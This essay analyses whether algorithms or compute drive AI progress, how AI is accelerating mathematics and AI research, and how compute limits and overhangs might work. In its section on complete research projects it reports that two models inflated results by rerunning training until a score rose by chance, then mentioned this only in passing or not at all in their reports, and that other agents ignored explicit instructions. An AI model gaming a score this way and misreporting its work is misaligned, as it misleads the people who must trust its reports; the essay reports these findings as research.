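Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Part of his evidence is that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Many used far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, which also reports that his colleague McCandlish said some of these models had advanced the frontier and much of the recent gain came from algorithms. For that reason, Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower the compute threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations.

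The disclosure is good evidence that a company can reach the frontier without enormous training runs. It is weaker evidence about the share of progress that comes from methods, because Anthropic hasn't published the compute used for each model. If its training runs doubled in size each year while its methods improved sixfold, methods would account for 72% of the combined growth. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so their share may differ.

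The arrival of reasoning models supports Kaplan's view that a change in method can matter a great deal, although some of the gain came from extra compute. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist examined the capabilities index company by company and found that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor, about two, but only in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for this, whereas nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) doesn't allow outsiders to determine which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

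Pachocki writes that around 2017 OpenAI came to see compute as the main driver of progress, after larger computers had steadily improved its work on games, robotics and language. The company then sought far more compute than it had planned for and concentrated on a few methods that scaled well. He regards new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling", and observes that important algorithmic progress tends to accompany access to compute.

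OpenAI's recent results don't show which of the two views is right, because the company hasn't said how much of the fall in loss came from research and how much from compute. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though he thinks this unlikely himself.

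Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than their emphasis suggests. Kaplan describes what made recent models better, while Pachocki describes what allowed researchers to find the improvements. A new training method can account for most of the difference between two models even if its inventors needed a large computer to discover it. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Their practical disagreement is about what would happen to methods if compute stopped growing.

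### Halting one factor and leaving the other

The table below compares two policies over three years. One halts all new methods while training compute keeps growing, and the other freezes training compute while research continues. Each figure is the number of years of normal progress that would still occur, measured by the logarithm of effective compute. All figures assume perfect enforcement and a sixfold yearly gain from methods before the halt. Compute grows fourfold a year except in the second row, where it doubles.

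| Reading of the evidence | Only methods halted | Only compute growth halted |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and compute contribute independently | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| Methods dominate, as Kaplan says of recent progress | 0.8 years | 2.2 years |
| Half of the gain from methods needs growing scale | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| Compute drives discovery, as Pachocki believes | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |

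In the first row, halting algorithmic improvements is slightly more effective than freezing compute, but either policy leaves substantial growth. In the second row, the case for limiting research is much stronger, because freezing compute would prevent little more than a quarter of the progress.

The third row reverses the order, based on a rough reading of Gundlach and colleagues. They estimate a gain of less than 100-fold for small models, which is about half of the full 6,930-fold gain when measured in logarithms. If new methods still depend on scale to that extent, freezing compute would remove much of their benefit as well as stop compute from growing. If Davidson is right about recent progress, the true result is closer to the first row.

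The last row assumes that frozen compute would cut the yearly gain from methods from sixfold to twofold. The twofold figure is a guess, and it would be too low if researchers could find most improvements in small experiments or use AI to choose better experiments. If Pachocki is right, the 1.3 years for a research ban also seems optimistic, because developers who kept building larger computers would keep coming across new methods, and a government would have to stop them from using them.

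## Whether AI speeds up theory and algorithm work first

Most estimates of algorithmic progress cover years when people did nearly all the research. AI systems now do some of it, and they may speed up some kinds of research much sooner than others. Many people expect mathematics and algorithm design to change first, because a computer can check a proof or time a program quickly and with little computing power, whereas a company may need weeks and thousands of chips to find out whether a new training method works. If so, AI could lead to a surge of new theorems well before it speeds up improvements in AI models.

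### Why cheap checking helps

In reinforcement learning, developers can train a model on millions of its attempts if a program can grade them. The proof checker Lean, for example, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, but no comparable program can grade a research plan.

Cheap checking helps again once the model is in use. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

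1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. With 5,000 attempts at a proof, the chance of at least one success is about 99%, and a proof checker can identify a proof that works. But a researcher who has 3,000 GPU-hours and needs 100 to test each new training method can make only 30 attempts, which gives a 3% chance of at least one success.

The checker also has to be reliable. If it wrongly accepted 1% of failures, it would pass about 50 bad answers along with the five or so good ones, and someone would still have to tell them apart. Lean hardly ever accepts an invalid proof, but in deep learning, random variation between training runs can easily make a useless change look like an improvement.

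If this argument is right, AI should speed up theory and work on algorithms that can be scored automatically before it speeds up research that needs long experiments or judgement about which questions are worth asking. Other sciences face the same difficulty. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

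Deep learning research can also be partly scored automatically, because a program can quickly compute a trained model's pre-training loss. But training the model is expensive, and so is training larger ones to see whether the improvement holds at scale. Mathematics also requires some judgement, since Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem was worth proving.

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

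A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. A textbook method sorts the links by length and adds them one at a time, skipping any that would close a loop. Because of the sorting, its running time grows slightly faster than the number of links. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found a method whose average running time is proportional to the number of links, but it relies on random choices. Computer scientists spent the next three decades looking for an equally fast method that didn't use random choices.

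Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* on 23 November 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They said they had verified, simplified and clarified the result. The verification was essential because running an algorithm on examples can't establish that it is fast on every possible network. The discovery probably won't make practical software noticeably faster, since a deterministic method that Bernard Chazelle published in 2000 was already very close to linear.

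On the same day, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem. The question concerns two ways of combining the entries of a square matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a 20-by-20 matrix, each formula has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The minus signs in the determinant's formula make a shortcut possible, so a computer can calculate the determinant in a few thousand operations. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists. The new proofs establish that, over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in his post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), ranked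 this as the most important result of the year so far in computational complexity.

Both companies supplied Lean versions of their proofs, so other mathematicians only have to confirm that the formal statement matches Valiant's question, which is much less work than checking every step.

The models built on a great deal of human work. Valiant posed the problem, other researchers spent decades developing techniques and learning which approaches fail, and programmers built Lean. Khanna and colleagues also started with a precisely stated problem and a long literature. But in the minimum spanning tree paper, the models supplied the main ideas, a much larger contribution than speeding up a mathematician's calculations. OpenAI's faster Fourier transform, published in October, is another sign that AI can now find new results in theory.

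The speedup across the whole field is harder to estimate, because a list of famous successes leaves out failed attempts and companies have good reason to concentrate their computing power on famous problems. Still, these results strongly support the claim that theory, where precise questions and reliable checking are most common, is one of the first areas in which AI has made independent discoveries.

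### Algorithms with an automatic score

AI began to improve working algorithms before it settled major questions in theory. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply four-by-four complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs when applied twice. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

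Google also used AlphaEvolve on the code that trains Gemini. The system found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips, which made that part of the code 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. This sort of optimisation used to take engineers weeks, but with AlphaEvolve it took days of automated experiments. Engineers still had to choose the code and write the evaluator.

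Here an AI system was improving the training of AI models, as people who worry about recursive self-improvement had predicted, but the gain was small. Methods that improve sixfold a year gain 1% about every two days. The small gain is understandable, because Google's engineers had already optimised the code heavily and the part the system improved took up only a small share of the training time.

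The gains can be much larger when the starting code is poor. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Anthropic reasonably calls Claude superhuman at this task, but a company couldn't expect anything like a 52-fold gain on training code its engineers had already tuned.

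An automatic score can also leave out what researchers care about. Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, gave Astra ten open problems that commercial software had failed to solve in nine years, taken from a public library of scheduling, routing and similar problems. A single agent outperformed all human-designed software at finding and proving the best solutions, usually within an hour. Astra could search the internet, and in a few cases the literature already contained the answer.

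Rybin then asked Astra to minimise a measure of error for a small network that classifies images. Astra lowered the error and the network classified every training image correctly, but it was right on only 70% of new images, compared with 85% for a network trained in the usual way. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rybin had presented the task as pure optimisation and Astra used neither a GPU nor the standard training method. But deep learning researchers want a network that works on new data, and Astra had optimised a different quantity.

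Ordinary software has a similar problem. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of real projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. Such tests may not check whether code is clear or fits the rest of the project. AI therefore has an early advantage in automatically scored algorithm work, but only as far as the score measures what people want.

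### From mathematics to pre-training

After watching AI succeed suddenly in mathematics, Pachocki suggested that pre-training could see "a similar avalanche" of advances "as soon as 2027". OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year. After an upgrade, solutions began to appear in a single thread on the company's chat system. In his essay for OpenAI, he calls the experience "deeply surreal".

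Paul Christiano, who helped invent a widely used method of training models from human feedback, expects something similar. According to the introduction to his November lectures, he expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research "the way it already has maths".

Pachocki's forecast rests mainly on the comparison with mathematics, because he credits most of OpenAI's pre-training gains in 2026 to long-term research and compute, not automation. In the same footnote, he says that AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models.

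The comparison is plausible for simple ideas that people have overlooked. A model could propose thousands of changes to an architecture, test them on tiny networks and pass the best ones to larger experiments. If many such ideas remain in deep learning, as Pachocki believes, progress could speed up even if each large experiment takes as long as before.

But small experiments are a poor check on ideas, such as the transformer, whose value appears mostly at scale. An AI system that ranked architectures by their results on very small models might have ranked the transformer far too low. Mathematics doesn't have this problem, because a valid proof stays valid when someone uses it on a larger problem. Pachocki's 2027 date is a reasonable warning, but the mathematical results alone don't make it likely.

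### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The best public evidence on deep learning research comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR's staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, examined internal measurements and scores for unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews. They found that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, according to extracts reproduced by thezvi.

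On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's staff attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though they consider this number very uncertain. If it is right, then without that help Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR's staff also think other causes played a large role in late 2025, which is consistent with nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic had begun large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

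Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls on the company's chat system, some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR's staff treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally fast. Invented figures show how a 12-fold gain could coexist with a doubling. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and has no effect on the other 45%, the total time falls to

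0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.50

so the company moves about twice as fast. The unaffected part might consist of waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to try next.

METR's estimate could be too high or too low. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in models' wider abilities. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But the acceleration could soon exceed the estimate if AI takes over more of the research. METR's staff saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, though they changed their minds several times about possible bottlenecks and are not confident in this conclusion.

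Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and METR says that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Anthropic supplied the data and could redact them, so readers have to trust METR more than they should need to. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, which makes its judgment a little easier to trust.

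AI mostly assisted Anthropic's researchers rather than working independently. ETV Bharat quotes Sam McCandlish's summary of METR's view that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". Deep learning research can therefore speed up a good deal before AI can do the hardest parts.

### What OpenAI's agents can finish alone

OpenAI has published more detail about which tasks its agents can complete. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates that agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely with the kind of work, as the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also describes:

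| Work | Tasks finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Checkability explains only part of this pattern. An agent monitoring a training run can compare the loss with its expected course and quickly see when something has gone wrong. An engineer can also check the code that serves a model to users by running and timing it, but agents failed at three-quarters of those tasks. This is probably because serving code has to work with a large private system under heavy load, so an agent's code can pass every test the agent knows about and still be unusable to the company. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that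 appears finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human correction.

The rise from 23% to 46% may also overstate the improvement in the models, as OpenAI warns. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they may have learned to give agents the tasks that suit them.

More completed tasks don't necessarily mean faster progress either. In October each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays a day, 11 times as much as in May. But on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, its frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only modestly more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. The two figures use different versions of the index and cover different periods, so the comparison is rough. In a September report, OpenAI said that overall progress was probably slower than its activity measures suggested.

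OpenAI also asked 101 employees in its research division what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute. The answers suggest that these employees rely heavily on agents and would find a given percentage cut in compute worse than the same cut in staff. This fits the view that deep learning research is short of experiments as well as ideas.

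### Complete research projects

Short tasks leave out much of what a researcher does. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested models on a whole project, in which they had to invent a post-training method. The benchmark for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

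Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time and left out improvements that didn't come from the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Epoch AI put Fable 5's result at 2% of the human gain, and Owen and Bye conclude that its technique did not improve performance.

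When they stopped making progress, both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Their transcripts show that they recognised the problem, and Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. The experiment's numerical score was an unreliable checker because it was noisy enough for the models to exploit, so people had to examine every result.

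Newer models did somewhat better but had an unfair advantage, because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. Part of the difficulty was therefore implementing the idea, in addition to coming up with it.

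In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Instead of using a score, they asked the original authors to grade the agents' papers. The agents managed the engineering on both projects, but the authors rejected both results. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, members of the team report that the agents abandoned their most ambitious targets within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterward. The agents also ignored explicit instructions about exploration time and maximum paper length.

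The agents couldn't have memorised the answers, because the work was unpublished. But two projects are a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Owen and Bye likewise tested only one invention. Their results also don't rule out the sudden change that Pachocki expects, because the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol had a loss of about 0.82, well above the 0.76 at which OpenAI's models started solving open problems in mathematics.

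Anthropic got a much better result on the AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as one trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so again a high score on the test problem didn't fully show how useful the method was.

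### Which work came first

AI is contributing more to new deep learning ideas, but people still supply most of them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers traced the main ideas behind two models. The pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, which appeared in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

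Models may be getting better at research judgement too. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked different versions of Claude what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each suggestion to what the researcher did. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best model of April 2026. This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when they had chosen badly. Anthropic also argues that judgement matters less than people think, since most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI would take over deep learning research faster, although the failures at Epoch AI show that models still struggle to fix what breaks.

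The claim that AI speeds up theory first is right if it refers to independent discovery. By November 2026, models were producing the main ideas behind major theorems, while AI researchers were only starting to credit models with important ideas about pre-training. Work on algorithms that can be scored automatically began to change even earlier, with AlphaEvolve in 2025, though the best-known gain for AI training was only 1%.

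But deep learning research sped up before these discoveries. Progress at Anthropic began to accelerate around October 2025, more than a year before the VP ≠ VNP proofs, and according to METR, AI assistance now accounts for most of that acceleration. AI agents helped largely by writing code and running experiments, which they can do without a great new idea. A government that waited for AI to transform mathematics before expecting faster AI research would already have been late.

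## What automated research does to a limit

As AI systems take over more of the research, limiting human researchers slows progress less and limiting computing power slows it more, because the same chips can run both the experiments and the AI agents that plan them. How much this changes depends on whether extra labour can make up for missing experiments. The effect of a limit on training also depends on what happens to the methods that people and agents keep discovering while it is in force.

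### A model of research speed

Economists have a simple formula for inputs that can partly replace each other. Applied to AI research, it is

R = [½L^ρ + ½K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is the speed of research, L is research labour (people and AI together) and K is experiment compute. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is close to 1, a company short of chips can make up for it with more research labour. When ρ is far below zero, the scarcer input determines the speed, and adding more of the other barely helps.

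The numbers below are only illustrative. A company starts with one unit of human labour and one of experiment compute, so R = 1 whatever the value of ρ. It then adds nine units of AI labour. Research speed rises to 4.33 if ρ = 0.5 (easy substitution), but only to 1.82 if ρ = −1 (hard substitution), in which case no amount of further labour could raise it above 2. The table shows how much three different limits each reduce research speed, before and after the company adds AI labour.

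| Limit | Before, easy substitution | Before, hard substitution | After, easy substitution | After, hard substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human researchers stop work | 27% | 33% | 4% | 0.5% |
| No AI labour in research | 0% | 0% | 77% | 45% |
| Half as much compute for everything | 27% | 33% | 46% | 50% |

Losing half its people takes away half of a company's research labour before automation, but only 5% afterwards, when people supply just a tenth of that labour. The effect on progress is smallest when it is hard to substitute labour for experiments, because the company already has far more labour than its experiments can use.

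Barring AI labour returns the company to a speed of 1 in either case, but the company loses more when substitution is easy because AI had added more. METR's rough figures for Anthropic, about twice the earlier pace with AI and 1.2 times without it, imply a loss of 40%. That is close to the loss in the case where substitution is hard, but the nine units are invented, so the match is not evidence about the true value of ρ.

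Halving all compute leaves the company with half its experiments and 4.5 units of AI labour instead of nine. Research then slows by about half, whether substitution is easy or hard. If the company lost half its experiments but kept all its agents, research would slow by 14% with easy substitution and 48% with hard substitution. If it lost only half its agents, research would slow by 35% with easy substitution and 7% with hard substitution. A government that doesn't know how easy substitution is can therefore rely on a compute limit more than on the other two, as long as the compute limit covers agents as well as experiments.

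The formula treats AI labour as a full replacement for human labour, which overstates what AI can do at present. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead models research as many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do, though that share shrinks as AI improves. While people are still needed for some tasks, losing half of them would slow research by more than the table suggests. If every project had to wait for a human decision, losing half of them would halve the pace of research. The model leaves out the compute used for experiments, so it can't show when a shortage of chips would hold research back.

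A company may also have more agents than it can use. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that standard growth models let any number of researchers usefully work at once. In his example, a robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because they have to find, install and test one improvement before they start on the next. Training runs also contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a million agents are useful only if they don't repeat each other's work. If a company had a large surplus of agents, a limit that removed the surplus would slow its research very little. With better ways of coordinating agents, the company could use more of them, so the same limit would slow it more.

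### Evidence on labour and experiments

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily labour replaces compute. Wages rose during those years while the price of computation fell steeply. If companies respond by buying much more compute per employee, labour and compute are probably good substitutes. Economists express the strength of this response as the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is related to ρ by ρ = 1 − 1/σ. The easy case above corresponds to σ = 2 and the hard case to σ = 0.5.

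The baseline estimate was σ = 2.58, or ρ = 0.61, which makes substitution slightly easier than in the easy case. In a second version, researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and these cost more as the models grow, even though each operation costs less. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. The company in the illustration would then gain nothing from its nine units of AI labour and lose nothing if a government banned them, while halving its compute would halve its research. A value of zero is hard to reconcile with the recent acceleration at Anthropic, most of which METR attributes to AI.

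The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would still hold. If it changed a lot, both could be wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so its very close fit is weak evidence for it. When they calculated compute prices differently, the baseline estimate of σ fell to 0.89, which would make labour and compute complements.

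*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these results inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. It suggests that companies could give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. OpenAI has done something fairly close to this by surveying its staff on what they would give up to keep their agents.

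Capping only training runs could backfire if researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models. If a government freezes the size of the largest run but lets a company double its research compute, the company can run twice as many experiments at that size. By this reasoning, the cap has to cover research compute as well, as Calero's does.

Barnett catalogued past innovations and, for each one, added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the hardware. The transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. FlashAttention, a faster way to do the transformer's central calculation, took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations on hardware equivalent to two or three H100s. Both teams could have worked under a cap of eight H100s. ZeRO, a technique for spreading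 training across many chips, used hardly any operations but needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s, so its team could not have developed it under that cap. About half the innovations would have been possible under the eight-H100 cap, and about half under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute.

Among innovations that used significant compute, the number of operations each one used grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If these trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s, far more chips than the MIRI draft would allow without monitoring.

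Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests of whether a method works at scale. Epoch AI cites multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. In 2019 researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem, so its value became clear only as models grew. Under a strict cap, someone might have invented it without anyone adopting it. But researchers with few chips would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. AI agents could help them do so, but the innovations in the catalogue date from before agents did much research, so they don't indicate how much compute agents would save.

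A compute limit would slow progress much more if new methods come from spending on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from that assumption. It measures capability by time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that AI can complete. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, and in the paper's model the two rates must be proportional. If compute grew half as fast, a time horizon that had doubled every six months would double every twelve. But the model assumes that AI research can't accelerate while compute is fixed, so it can't show what a compute limit would do once AI does most of the research.

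### Research that speeds itself up

The danger for any compute limit is that better methods make AI a better researcher, which then finds still better methods on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. In their model it happens when

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

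They estimate the return to research by comparing how fast algorithmic efficiency and companies' research resources have grown. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. The effect of efficiency on capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, is about 6.5. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

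The estimate of the current value comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit of AI was close to zero. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9% per point. Even this is probably an overestimate, because people tend to exaggerate such gains and labour is only one part of research.

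The gap between 9% and 15% could disappear. If methods improved sixfold a year while research inputs tripled, the return to research would be 1.63, and the threshold would fall to about 9%. Faster growth in inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each extra point to keep rising. Their calculation gives some reason to think the threshold has not been reached, but it can't show how far away it is.

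An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the compute used by that process, training would still need half as much compute as before. Agents may also run out of easy improvements. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Their early improvements were cheap, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and their returns diminished much more slowly. If the same is true of larger models, a ban on AI labour would set a company back less in the long run than the agents' early successes suggest.

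In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers how automated research would affect a treaty like MIRI's. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on only a few. Once a model can do AI research, people can use it to find new methods without a large training run. Barnett therefore thinks governments should prevent the training of such models, since restraining their use afterwards would be much harder.

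Waiting rules for new models slow this loop directly, whereas restrictions on human researchers do not.

### Methods that build up behind a limit

A limit on training runs doesn't stop researchers from finding better ways to train. Researchers may accumulate a stock of unused methods, known as an overhang, which a company could apply all at once when the limit ends. Unused chips create an overhang in the same way.

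Suppose a government freezes training for one year. Before the freeze, methods improved sixfold a year and training compute grew fourfold, so effective compute grew 24-fold. The next table shows how much effective compute would jump in the first training run after the freeze, and how much of the year's delay would last, if every stored method worked immediately and growth then returned to its old rate.

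| What continues during the year | Jump in effective compute | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Methods improve sixfold, chips grow fourfold | 24-fold | None |
| Methods improve threefold, chips grow fourfold | 12-fold | 2.6 months |
| Methods improve sixfold, chips stay the same | 6-fold | 5.2 months |
| Methods stay the same, chips grow fourfold | 4-fold | 6.8 months |
| Both stay the same | None | 12 months |

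The second row might apply if researchers had to work without the more capable models that the freeze prevented. The fourth row provides the strongest argument for restricting algorithm research together with training, as Larsen and colleagues propose for pre-training. If only training were frozen, AI could be just as capable a year later as it would have been without the freeze.

Progress is unlikely to catch up completely after a pause. It might return to the curve it would otherwise have followed, or it might resume at its old rate from where it stopped. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts expects an outcome between these two, because developers learn from each training run. A run of 10²⁸ operations would probably go better if the developer had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. A pause also interrupts the revenue, investment and AI assistance that would have helped research.

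The stored methods also have to work at the new scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) examines how well advances carry over between small and large amounts of compute. Researchers under a cap might concentrate on methods that suit small runs, some of which would be useless in large ones. But Forethought notes that a method whose advantage grows with scale can have a larger effect if someone finds it later. It might cut the compute needed by a factor of three today and by a factor of 100 when developers have much more compute.

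A cap on compute might even speed up work on efficiency. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that frontier developers now neglect efficiency because they are busy getting any benefit at all from the largest computers available. If they couldn't move to larger computers, they might find savings that they could later apply at full scale. The essay itself expresses doubt about this, because companies already have every reason to look for better methods. Cunningham and colleagues take the possibility more seriously. They suggest that researchers may have found so many methods that favour large runs because those were the runs they had, and that an AI system told to improve itself on fixed compute might look for other kinds of methods.

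There are few historical examples of catch-up growth. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for an outside interruption followed by a rapid return to trend. The nearest match was the land speed record, which rose little or not at all between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War had diverted industry while engines kept improving. Once private buyers could get jet engines, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite return to its earlier trend.

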